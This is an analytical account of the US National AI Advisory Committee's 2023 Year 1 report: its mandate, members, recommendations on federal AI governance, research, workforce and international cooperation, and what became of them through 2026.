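# The US National AI Advisory Committee's Year 1 Report (2023)

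## The committee, its mandate and how the report was written

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the President on AI. Its Year 1 report, dated May 2023, was its first formal advice. The report gave the White House 14 objectives, such as a federal workforce able to use AI, and recommended 24 specific actions toward meeting them (NAIAC, 2023).

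The members wrote the report because Congress had ordered one when it set up the committee, and because they thought AI needed "immediate, significant, and sustained government attention." They addressed it first to President Joe Biden and the White House, then to members of Congress, and then to people who build AI or make policy about it.

### The 2020 Act and the committee's duties

Congress created the committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the defense authorization for that fiscal year. The Act also began a government-wide program, the National AI Initiative, with four purposes: to keep the United States ahead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare the workforce, and to coordinate AI research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A White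 House office, the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), coordinates the program. The committee advises the President and that office.

Under the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the committee works "solely as an advisory body." It cannot make rules, fund programs or direct an agency. The Commerce Department signed the charter in September 2021. NIST, the Commerce agency that administers the committee, expected to spend about $300,000 a year on travel, meetings and contractors, plus the time of one and a half staff. The committee is also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside panels that advise the government, so its meetings are normally open and the public can inspect its records.

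The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section lists thirteen subjects on which the committee is to give advice. Several concern how the Initiative is run: whether it is meeting its goals, how to balance its funding, and whether its strategic plan needs updating. Others are broader and include American competitiveness, job displacement, cooperation with allies, legal responsibility when an AI system breaks existing law, and whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethics, safety and security. The third subject, which Congress included almost two years before ChatGPT came out, is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence," a term for AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

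Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, described this mandate as both narrow and broad during a panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *The Future of AI* (2023). It was narrow in audience, because on a strict reading the committee was to advise the President and the White House, and broad in subject, because it covered roughly all of AI policy.

### Members and ethics rules

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members after consulting the heads of several other departments and offices. The department invited nominations in September 2021 through a Federal Register notice, *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), and received 487 by the October deadline. In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) announced 27 appointments; the charter requires at least nine members. Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned that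 October to take a post in the Commerce Department, leaving 26 members when the report was published. The chair, Miriam Vogel, runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that works against unconscious bias in AI. The vice chair, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google.

According to the biographies in the report, twelve of the 26 members worked for companies, seven for universities and five for nonprofits. One led a software trade association, BSA, and another directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation. Counting the trade association, industry held half the seats. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic each had an employee or founder on the committee, so a good part of the advice concerned products that members' own firms sold. Two smaller companies, Credo AI and Vera, sold tools for managing AI risk and might gain business if more organizations adopted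 such practices. Congress had also listed federal laboratories and disability rights organizations as possible sources of members, but none of the 26 worked for either.

All members served as special government employees, a status for outsiders whom the government appoints for their personal expertise. Manyika therefore did not formally represent Google, and Jack Clark did not formally represent Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. Members were unpaid, though their travel expenses could be covered. Each had to pass a security and conflict-of-interest review, file a financial disclosure statement, and certify that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. If they mentioned the committee while speaking publicly in a personal capacity, they had to say that the views were their own.

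The main safeguard bars members from taking part in a federal matter in which they, their spouse, their minor children or their employer have a financial stake. NAIAC applied this rule both to matters involving specific parties and to matters "of general applicability". The member must stay out of the deliberation and the vote unless an exception applies or they obtain a waiver. The rule could cover advice from AI company employees on how the government buys or regulates AI, so its effect depends heavily on the exceptions and waivers. Under the charter, members with a conflict also do not count toward the quorum on that matter.

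### From first meeting to publication

Congress wanted the first report within a year of January 1, 2021. The committee could hardly have met that deadline, since it had no members on January 1, 2022. The report was about sixteen months late by its cover date and nearly eighteen by its public announcement. About four months of that delay had passed before the members first met on May 4, 2022, and they then took roughly a year to produce the text. The law requires further reports only once every three years, but the committee chose to report more often, and NAIAC (2024) counted two annual reports by the end of the committee's second year.

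The members split into five working groups. Each member served in two, and the chair and vice chair were attached to all five. The groups spent the first several months gathering information. They heard from federal agencies, and in October 2022 the committee held a public meeting at Stanford with five expert panels, one for each group's subject. Speakers included Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, on research; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers on work; and Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's digital envoy in San Francisco, on international cooperation.

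ChatGPT appeared the next month, so the public panels came before the surge of interest in generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content). By Vogel's account, members began discussing proposals for the report at their third meeting, in North Carolina on February 10, 2023. The committee then had only about ten weeks until its public draft. This schedule may partly explain why the members left generative AI largely to their second and third years.

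The report lists three public committee meetings in the inaugural year, but NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists a fourth, on April 25, 2023, and Vogel also spoke of four. The two counts are easy to reconcile because the main purpose of the April meeting was to discuss the report itself, according to the Federal Register's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023) notice.

The public had little chance to influence the draft at that meeting. Written comments were due by 5 p.m. on April 24, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported the draft's release the following day. The agenda reserved about ten minutes for comments. NIST has no written submissions on file for the meeting. The committee had received 51 comments between May 2022 and March 2023, but only nine appear as separate letters, including ones from the Copyright Alliance, the Center for AI and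 Digital Policy and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The rest seem to be questions and remarks people entered when registering online for the first meeting.

MeriTalk counted 13 objectives and 23 actions in the draft, one fewer of each than in the version that went to the President. NIST announced the delivery on June 22, 2023, in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*.

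The main text presents the consensus of the full committee, but notes that it may not reflect every member's complete opinion. Individual views are clearer in the seven statements at the back, signed by ten members. Most are warm about the committee's work. The exception is a joint statement by Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, who wanted the committee to base its advice on a framework of civil and human rights.

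### Themes, terms and a missing subject

Between them the five working groups took on all thirteen statutory duties. Their work went into a report with four themes.

| Working group and chair | Statutory duties (by number) | Theme in the report | Objectives | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI: Victoria Espinel (BSA) | 10, 12 | Leadership in Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 |
| Research and development: Ayanna Howard (Ohio State) and Ashley Llorens (Microsoft) | 1, 3 | Leadership in Research and Development | 3 | 3 |
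| Workforce: Trooper Sanders (Benefits Data Trust) | 4, 13 | Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | 2 | 6 |
| Competitiveness: Yll Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project) | 2, 5–9 | No separate theme | – | – |
| International cooperation: Keith Strier (NVIDIA), after Zoë Baird | 11 | International Cooperation | 4 | 5 |

The competitiveness group had to work out how the government should organize and coordinate its own AI activities. But most of that advice appears under trustworthy AI, a slightly misleading heading because seven of its ten actions concern federal leadership, coordination or funding. The duty to follow progress toward artificial general intelligence, number 3 on the list, went to the research group, although that group's written remit covers American leadership and long-term investment and does not mention it.

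The committee took its central vocabulary from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST had published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, in any industry or country. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI risk), map (work out the setting in which a system will operate and whom it could affect), measure (test the system for the problems identified) and manage (decide what to do about them). Organizations are meant to repeat these steps throughout a system's life, since new risks can appear after release. NIST and outside groups can also write "profiles," which adapt the framework to one use, such as hiring or fair housing.

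The whole report relies on a definition of trustworthy AI from the same document. A trustworthy system is valid, reliable, safe, secure, resilient, accountable, transparent, explainable and interpretable. It also protects privacy, and its makers have kept harmful bias under control. The definition sets no threshold for any of these qualities and gives no rule for cases where they conflict, as when an explanation would expose private data.

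The committee's definition of an AI system, which also comes from the framework, is just as broad. It covers any machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that affect a real or virtual environment. Both a résumé filter and a large language model fit this definition. Vogel and Manyika used the setting to tell risky systems from harmless ones, writing in their opening letter that governance must start from the risks and benefits of a system "in a particular use case and for a particular audience."

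The report does not address AI in criminal justice, a use that Congress had singled out. The Act requires the chair to establish a subcommittee on law enforcement to advise on bias (including police use of facial recognition), data security, the adoption of AI by police and security bodies, and legal standards for privacy, civil rights and disability rights. Congress also wanted the committee's reports to include the subcommittee's findings. Vogel approved the subcommittee's creation in May 2022, but it had no members until April 2023, the month of the public draft. She and Manyika acknowledged the omission in their letter and left the subject to the new subcommittee. Under the charter, the subcommittee cannot advise the President directly; the full committee must first debate and adopt its recommendations.

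## Recommendations on governing AI in the federal government, and what became of them

When the committee began work, federal agencies already had binding instructions on AI, and many had not followed them. President Donald Trump had issued two executive orders in his first term. Executive Order 13859 (2019) required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, and Executive Order 13960 (2020) required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they used. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) states that 36 of 40 cabinet departments and independent regulators had published no plan, and that 13 of 23 large agencies with known AI uses had published no inventory.

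The White House had few people available to press for action on the recommendations. NAIIO, the coordinating office, had operated for most of its existence with three full-time-equivalent staff on loan and had been without a director since August 2022. Biden had never filled the post of US chief technology officer. Funding was also short, because Congress had authorized more than $1 billion for the National AI Initiative's work in fiscal year 2021 but appropriated only part of it, and agencies can spend only appropriated money.

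### The study behind the figures

The compliance figures come from a Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho. The study was not independent of the committee, since Ho was a member and the committee thanked Lawrence and Cui for supporting its work. However, they published their data and search method in the peer-reviewed version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), so others can check the figures. For each agency, they checked the web address where the document was supposed to be, searched the agency's site and the wider web, and went through the library at AI.gov. They searched in late October and November 2022, about six months before the committee's report came out, so some agencies may have complied in the meantime.

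The bigger difficulty was deciding which agencies had to comply. The 2019 order left that to an interagency committee. The researchers asked one of its members for the list, got no answer, and drew up their own. The 2020 order did not make clear whether an agency with no AI had to file an inventory saying so. That makes the figure of 13 out of 23 more informative than the Advisory Committee's other estimate, that around 80% of 220 agencies had published nothing, since many of those agencies may have had nothing to publish. The narrower figure is still somewhat uncertain. It works out at 56.5%, while the lowest estimate in the peer-reviewed version is 47%, so "about half" is a safe reading.

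Some of the documents agencies published had little content. The Energy Department filed a regulatory plan with "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it was planning.

Lawrence and colleagues also identified 45 requirements in the two orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could confirm that the government had met about a quarter of them. It had missed the deadline on seven, and they could not tell from public records whether it had met 26. They blamed vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership.

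### Ten actions

The committee proposed ten actions under its trustworthy AI theme. The President could take several of them alone, by signing an order or appointing someone, but Congress had to provide most of the funding.

| Action | Who would act, and how | Cost or size given |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the AI RMF | President, by executive order; OMB, through procurement guidance | Pilot in at least three agencies |
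| Fill vacant White House AI posts | President and the White House science office, by appointment | Two posts |
| Fund NAIIO | President or Congress | At least six full-time staff |
| Create a Chief Responsible AI Officer | President, possibly by executive order | One permanent post |
| Establish an Emerging Technology Council | White House | None |
| Fund NIST's AI work | Congress, through appropriations | None |
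| Put a senior official in charge of AI in each agency | President, by executive order, followed by an OMB memo | None |
| Finish carrying out existing AI laws and orders | OMB and agencies, with more money from Congress | None |
| Help small and medium-sized organizations | Task force of four agencies | None |
| Strengthen civil rights enforcement | Congress and the Justice Department | At least $4.45 million |

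Only the last includes a dollar amount. Leaving amounts out of the others is a real gap in a report meant to be "actionable," since a budget office cannot do much with a request for "adequate" funding.

The AI RMF is voluntary, so the committee recommended ways to increase its use. It proposed that the President order at least three agencies to apply the framework and report within a year on what they had learned. OMB, NAIIO or another body would then review the results and consider a wider rollout. The committee also suggested that OMB could guide agencies to buy only from contractors that had adopted the framework or something similar, and that the government could attach a similar condition to federal funding. Companies that depend on government contracts would then have little choice but to comply, though the framework would formally remain voluntary.

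The committee proposed three coordinators at the White House, with overlapping roles. NAIIO would get twice as many staff, all permanent. The Chief Responsible AI Officer would apply trustworthy AI principles across the government and lead a common strategy, working from either OMB or NAIIO. The committee left that choice open, though it matters because OMB can issue binding guidance and NAIIO mostly coordinates. The Emerging Technology Council would bring together 19 people, the heads of White House offices and ten cabinet departments, possibly chaired by the Vice President. It would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security. The committee thought the council could either fill in until NAIIO was stronger or become permanent.

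The members said they offered alternatives because the right design depended on relationships inside the White House. That is a reasonable excuse for an outside panel, but the President got three possible coordinators and little guidance on how they would divide the work.

Within agencies, besides a senior official, the committee wanted a published map of who was responsible for AI, a strategy for each agency, and regular meetings of deputy secretaries with AI on the agenda. It recommended that officials ask whether AI was the right solution before buying or building a system. The committee also wanted money to clear the backlog of existing duties. For example, the government's personnel office had still not created an AI job category that was due by July 2022. Another proposal would have directly funded an AI advisory center in the General Services Administration, which handles much federal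 purchasing, so that more agencies could use the center's services.

NIST needed money for staff, work on technical standards and facilities to test AI systems. Without tests, an organization following the AI RMF has no good way to carry out the step of measuring its risks.

Small and medium-sized organizations can rarely afford a department for trustworthy AI, so the committee suggested a task force from the Small Business Administration, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the General Services Administration to help them. The task force would set up a public-private body, funded jointly by government and industry, to develop and test practical methods, train people and release everything free of charge. The committee insisted that commercial considerations should not guide the body's work.

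### Civil rights enforcement

The tenth action mainly concerned AI outside government. Existing law forbids landlords and employers from discriminating, with or without software, but discrimination is hard to prove. To bring a case, government lawyers often have to persuade a court that someone plausibly suffered because of race, sex or another protected status, or because of a specific policy. But the company that runs the software holds the evidence: what data went into it, which details stand in for race or sex, and how results differ between groups.

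A civil investigative demand, which is an order to hand over documents or other information before any lawsuit begins, could help here. The Justice Department can already issue them in antitrust cases and in cases of fraud against the government, where the people under investigation also have good reason to hide what they did. Several other agencies have similar powers in civil rights matters, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for job discrimination and the housing department for housing discrimination. A demand must be "reasonably relevant" to the investigation, which limits speculative searches for wrongdoing.

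The committee asked the government to find out whether extending this power to the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division would be useful, but did not ask Congress to extend it. This caution seems right, since the committee had described an obstacle in general terms without pointing to an investigation that failed because of it.

Its other main request was for at least $4.45 million, in support of a budget proposal the department had already made. The department listed one attorney for civil rights work on AI and wanted 24 more staff, 15 of them attorneys. This request was probably out of date before the committee published it. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) reports that Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal year 2023, which began in October 2022. That matches the existing attorney plus the 15 requested,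 so Congress seems to have already granted at least that part. The committee also suggested fellowships and temporary assignments to bring technologists into the department.

### Executive Order 14110 and the committee's list of adoptions

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave many agencies tasks related to the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. The committee saw much of its own advice in the order. The "Adoptions to Date" section of NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists nine pieces of Year 1 advice, four of them about governance, alongside White House actions.

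The committee asked for a senior official in each agency to promote AI and manage its risks. Biden later ordered agencies to designate Chief AI Officers, a role that closely matches the committee's request.

The committee recommended an Emerging Technology Council that would cover emerging technologies in general and treat civil rights, the economy and security as equal concerns. This was partly met. Biden created a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies, but it dealt only with AI policy, including his executive order on AI.

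The AI RMF entry only loosely matches the committee's recommendation. The committee wrote that the order called on several agencies, including Homeland Security and Commerce, to adopt the framework. Unlike the other entries on the order, this one has no quotation or section number. It also does not mention a pilot with reports after a year, which was the most specific thing the committee had asked for.

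The fourth entry, on rights, is also a loose match. It refers to the statement by four members who wanted a rights-based approach, which was never a recommendation of the full committee. The committee paired it with passages in which Biden promised to protect civil rights and workers. The statement is closer to OMB's later guidance, which presumed that certain AI uses affected people's rights or safety and required agencies to assess those uses before putting them into service.

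The list therefore covers only three of the ten trustworthy AI actions. It omits the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the extra staff for NAIIO, the money for NIST, the task force for small organizations and the civil rights enforcement proposals. The government may have acted on these, but the committee had every reason to claim any success it knew of.

It is hard to establish whether the committee caused even the close matches. The committee wrote the list itself, and the list shows only that the order came after the recommendations. In a one-page summary of its work, NAIAC made the stronger claim that the order had "operationalized" many of its recommendations. Neither document quotes a White House official crediting the report.

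The ideas were also already in circulation. The committee acknowledged that a national commission on AI and security had recommended a White House technology coordinator in 2021, and that members of both houses of Congress had proposed one in 2021 and 2022. Ho and his co-authors had argued for senior leadership in their study. An official drafting the order could have taken the idea from one or more of these sources. The committee's draft was public six months before Biden signed the order, early enough to have influenced it.

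### Chief AI Officers, from the data to the 2025 rules

The committee began its recommendation on Chief AI Officers by pointing to the missing plans and inventories. Under the 2020 order, agencies had to name someone to coordinate the work, but they could give the job to junior staff with little authority. No law or order required a senior official to lead on AI. The committee compared this with a 2018 law that required every agency to appoint a chief data officer, after which OMB issued guidance on the role.

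The evidence that agencies had failed to comply is stronger than the evidence that weak leadership was the reason. Agencies with too little money or unclear instructions would also be expected to miss deadlines. But Lawrence and colleagues thought the health department's unusually full plan probably reflected a substantial internal effort to develop an AI strategy, which gives the leadership explanation some support.

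The committee proposed that each agency have an official senior enough to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate in the first place. The official would promote useful AI, oversee compliance and risk, and keep purchases in line with the agency's principles. An existing chief technology or information officer could take the role, or the agency could appoint a Chief AI Officer. The President would require this by executive order, and OMB would follow with a memo on how to choose and empower the officials. The requirement would cover at least the cabinet departments and the other large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act.

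Events followed this plan closely. Section 10 of Biden's order called for each agency to designate a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for coordinating its use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risk. OMB published draft guidance two days after the order and received 208 written comments, which it answered in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on March 28 and gave agencies 60 days to designate their officers. According to a summary by AHIMA, an association for health information professionals, the memo applied to all executive branch agencies except where it specified otherwise, so OMB went well beyond the committee's minimum.

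OMB would probably have issued some memo even without the committee. The AI in Government Act had required guidance on agencies' use of AI by October 2021, and in May 2023 the White House announced that a draft would come out that summer. But the Act did not require agencies to have a Chief AI Officer. If the committee made a difference, it was most likely by helping to get that post into guidance that OMB already had to issue.

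By July 2024 at least 57 agencies had appointed one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but this did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under the order. Three days into the term he signed Executive Order 14179. It directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of American dominance in AI, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

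On April 3, 2025, OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It kept the Chief AI Officers, the yearly inventories and a council to coordinate agencies. Any agency without an officer had 60 days to name one. Large agencies also had 180 days to publish an AI strategy, which the committee had also wanted. OMB based the memo partly on the AI in Government Act and the 2020 order, both from Trump's first term, which helps explain why so much of the system outlasted Biden's order.

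A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy." OMB also merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI," and gave agencies until April 2026 to meet its minimum safeguards for such systems or stop using them.

The committee had wanted one senior person who could turn down an unsuitable AI tool. In the 2025 memo, OMB told agencies to let their heads delegate decisions about acceptable risk to officials throughout the agency, to allow quick action. OMB still required agencies to stop using any high-impact system whose risks they could not properly reduce.

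## Recommendations on research, workforce and international cooperation, and what became of them

Most of the committee's other 14 recommended actions were harder to carry out than appointing Chief AI Officers, because a university, a shared computing network or an international institute needs money from Congress year after year. NAIAC later matched 11 of the 14 to passages in Biden's executive order, though most of them correspond only loosely. The computing network is the clearest success. It was still growing in 2026, on a much smaller budget than its planners wanted.

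### Research

The committee wanted the government to spend more on sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people, institutions and settings around it. It argued that no one can predict a system's effects from its technical properties alone. A tool that diagnoses a disease accurately in tests, for example, does little good if nurses have no time to use it. Researchers can find such problems by interviewing users, watching people at work, studying usage logs and auditing systems after release. They also ask whether AI suits the problem at all.

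The committee called for "broad, substantial investments" but named no amount. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund basic research and new methods, NAIIO would support work on how the findings should shape policy, and NIST would develop tests and standards that organizations could easily apply. The committee also suggested prizes and career grants for researchers in the field.

The case for studying AI in its setting is sound, but the committee had less evidence for its claim that doing so during development leads to significantly better results. It cited a paper on how tasks pass between people and machines, a book on bias in search engines and a book on the electronic monitoring of truck drivers. Such works can show how technology goes wrong when designers neglect its setting, but they do not compare projects that used sociotechnical methods with similar projects that did not.

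NAIAC's later list contains no White House action on this recommendation. Outsiders would have had trouble detecting any increase in agencies' spending on sociotechnical research, because the government had no system for identifying such research among the projects it funded.

The committee proposed an AI Research and Innovation Observatory to fill such gaps. Its staff would help agencies label and report their AI projects, budgets and uses consistently, since AI work inside a larger project, such as a medical study, often goes unreported. The observatory would combine this information with research from companies, universities and other countries to identify fields that were advancing quickly or that scientists had neglected. It would then brief agencies and publish a report at least every three years, ideally more often.

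Three years is a long time for an observatory meant to give officials "up-to-date knowledge" of AI. ChatGPT alone changed the public debate within the committee's first year. The observatory would also have depended on the agencies for much of its data, and many of them had not published their AI inventories. The committee gave no budget for the observatory and left open where it would be housed. The observatory does not appear in the list of adoptions.

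The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) had much more planning behind it. Students, nonprofits, small companies and many university researchers cannot afford the computing power and data that leading AI research requires. In the same 2020 Act that created NAIAC, Congress asked for a task force to plan a shared resource for them. The NAIRR Task Force published its plan in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), and NAIAC recommended that the White House and Congress carry it out.

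Under the plan, researchers would use one portal to request computing time, datasets, software and training from many providers. An independent operator would run the portal but would not own all the machines. Every two years, the government would spend $750 million on a new round of providers, each of which would serve for six years. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force put the total at $2.6 billion over six years.

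NAIAC supported this rotation "in the strongest terms" because it feared that a national AI cloud could further centralize power within industry. If the government rented computing from one or two large companies, researchers would get more access but would still depend on the same firms. With several providers and regular competition, no single firm could easily control the resource. The warning carries some weight because so many of the committee's members came from industry.

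Biden ordered a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and NSF launched it in January 2024. He cited the recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force in the order, and the task force had suggested starting with a pilot. NAIAC therefore backed a plan that was already well advanced.

The pilot connected researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft and was due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. It continued past that date. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that it served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center,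 with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. They will build the national portal, coordinate providers and train users.

NSF is paying $35 million over five years for the center. That is $7 million a year, or 11% to 13% of what the task force had budgeted for much the same job. NSF has also started a $100 million program for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Other agencies and companies also contribute resources, so these two sums understate what researchers receive, but they are still far below the $750 million the task force wanted for each round of providers.

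NAIRR outlasted Biden's order, and its supporters now describe it in the Trump administration's terms. NSF said the plan for an operations center was consistent with the White House AI Action Plan. The center's deputy director linked it to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. One of the task force's original goals for NAIRR was to increase the diversity of AI researchers, but the goals Bruch lists refer only to expanding and training the workforce.

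The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. Senators from both parties reintroduced their version on April 29, 2026, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The House science committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0 that June, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the House bill as introduced would have run NAIRR on donations from agencies and industry instead of new federal money. That would fit poorly with NAIAC's warning about industry power, because a company that donates computing can decide how much to give and when to stop.

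### Workforce

The workforce theme began with labor market data. The committee cited an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that by 2030 automation could take over at least a third of the work in about 60% of jobs. Workers who have to change jobs need to know which skills local employers want, but the federal labor market data system relies heavily on national surveys, which give little regional detail and do not show changes as they happen.

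The committee asked the Labor Department to produce real-time data with enough detail for state and local use. It wanted more money for state computer systems and closer attention to gig workers. The department's Bureau of Labor Statistics had requested $673.4 million for fiscal year 2023, up from $587 million, and the committee urged the department to keep making strong budget requests. Detailed data can expose individuals, so the committee wanted the department to follow the Census Bureau's rule, which allows only statistical uses and forbids publishing anything that identifies a person or business.

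This recommendation has no match in NAIAC's list. The department's own two-year plan already included much of the work, so the committee was largely backing a project that was under way.

Four more actions concerned the government's own staff, though one mostly introduces the other three. In 2021 one federal agency told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that it had more than 2,000 openings for people with digital skills. The committee blamed low pay, slow hiring and security clearance procedures, and a lack of training for existing employees.

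Its most ambitious remedy was a United States Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university modeled on the military academies. The first class of 500 students would repay their education with five years of government service. The idea came from the 2021 national commission on AI and security. NAIAC added courses in public administration and the social side of technology to the commission's technical curriculum.

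Even if the academy had opened in 2024, students on a four-year course would not have graduated until 2028, and 500 graduates could have filled at most a quarter of the openings at that one agency. To produce more graduates, the committee proposed a compact with existing colleges, which would train several times as many students on the same five-year terms. Those graduates could also work for state, local or tribal governments.

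For current employees, the committee recommended new AI career fields, incentives to study, and an introductory course like Finland's Elements of AI. It also wanted to strengthen teams of technologists, including 18F, a group in the General Services Administration that helped other agencies with digital projects.

A National Reserve Digital Corps, another of the 2021 commission's ideas, could bring in outside experts more quickly. Members would serve up to 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers, which would suit people unwilling to give up a private-sector salary. Like NAIAC's members, they would be special government employees, with the same potential for conflicts of interest.

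NAIAC matched all these staffing proposals with one passage of Biden's order, in which he told senior officials to identify where the government most needed AI talent and to find faster ways of hiring. This passage overlaps with the advice on short-term talent, but it did not establish the academy, the compact or the reserve corps. In the list, NAIAC also misdescribed its own compact as a way for academy graduates to complete degrees at other institutions. The compact was originally meant to train many more students than the academy could take.

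The last workforce action was to make immigration easier for people with technical skills. Foreign-born people made up more than half of the US AI workforce and about 66% of US AI graduates, but many could not easily stay. H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, were limited to 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and applicants had to enter a lottery. Permanent residency had a separate limit for each country, so Indian immigrants, who made up 38% of AI graduate students, could wait decades for it.

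These figures are good evidence that the system turned away people the country had trained. They do not show how many more visas the government should offer, and the committee recommended lowering barriers without proposing a number. It also did not address the common objection that more visas could hurt American workers' pay or job prospects, which belonged in a chapter about the US workforce.

In his order, Biden partly responded by telling the Secretary of Homeland Security to review and modernize immigration routes for AI experts, including people of extraordinary ability, holders of advanced degrees and startup founders. This was more specific than the committee's advice, but the passage NAIAC quoted did not cover the H-1B limit or the country quotas, the two obstacles it had described in most detail. Congress sets both, so Biden could not have removed them by order. Trump later revoked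 the order, which ended its instructions on hiring and immigration.

### International cooperation

The committee wanted the United States to lead a group of allies that would set the standards for AI. It presented this partly as a contest over values, in which democracies had to stay ahead. The committee named China only once in the international chapter, when it remarked that "even China" had restricted deepfakes and other AI-generated media, though the law applied to companies and not to the government. It also suggested building a shared understanding among "the widest possible set of nation-states," which could include China, but it did not say whether or how the United States should work with a rival.

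The committee recommended new agreements to build and share AI systems for public purposes, support for existing groups such as the G7, and perhaps an international summit. Some of this happened. Britain, rather than the United States, hosted a major summit on AI safety in 2023, and NAIAC reported that the State Department was helping lead the G7's work on AI principles.

Under these plans, NIST would also work with the State Department to translate the AI RMF, hold workshops at international institutions and advise foreign governments. The committee hoped the framework would become a "common language" on AI risk, as it said NIST's cybersecurity framework had. If regulators in different countries used similar terms and steps, they could cooperate more easily and companies could reuse much of their compliance work. American companies would benefit in particular, since they would already know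 the framework.

The State Department had two new technology offices, the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, announced in April 2022, and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, set up in January 2023. The committee wanted both offices to hire outside experts and help place technology officers at American missions abroad. It called for Congress to "fully fund" them but gave no figure. Congress had just directed the department to give the bureau the full amount the administration had requested for fiscal year 2023, so the committee was in effect asking for an increase.

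Its climate proposal was the least developed. Climate models work well for the whole planet but poorly for a single locality, which makes them less useful to governments planning for floods or heat. AI could help through "digital twins," detailed computer simulations of the Earth, but training large systems uses a lot of electricity and water. Under the proposal, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the State Department would establish an international coalition to work on both problems. The committee named no members, budget or first project.

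NAIAC later matched its proposed coalition with Biden's instruction to the Energy Department to expand partnerships that would use the department's computers to build foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for science, energy and national security. The partners could include foreign allies, and the work could include preparing for climate risks, but the two plans have little else in common. Different agencies would lead them, and the instruction had a much broader purpose and did not call for an international coalition, so it is fairer to count it as related work than as adoption of the recommendation.

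The committee's most detailed international proposal was a Multilateral AI Research Institute. It had backing from the 2021 commission and from a May 2022 paper by Stanford HAI (2022), the AI institute where committee member Daniel Ho was a senior fellow. NSF would run it with the State Department from a physical center in the United States, linked to laboratories and universities abroad. Founding members would include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and poorer countries would have a way to take part. By pooling money and researchers, the allies could do work that would be hard for one country alone.

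NSF could start the institute without a new law, but the committee wanted Congress to authorize it and provide at least $60 million over five years. At $12 million a year, the program would have been modest, with less than a quarter of the funding the task force wanted for NAIRR's operator alone.

NAIAC put the institute, the alliances, the AI RMF and the State Department offices in a single entry on its list. The passage it quoted from Biden's order directed the Secretary of State and others to lead work on an international framework for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. The passage fits the general advice on alliances, but it does not fund the two offices, spread the AI RMF or create a research institute.

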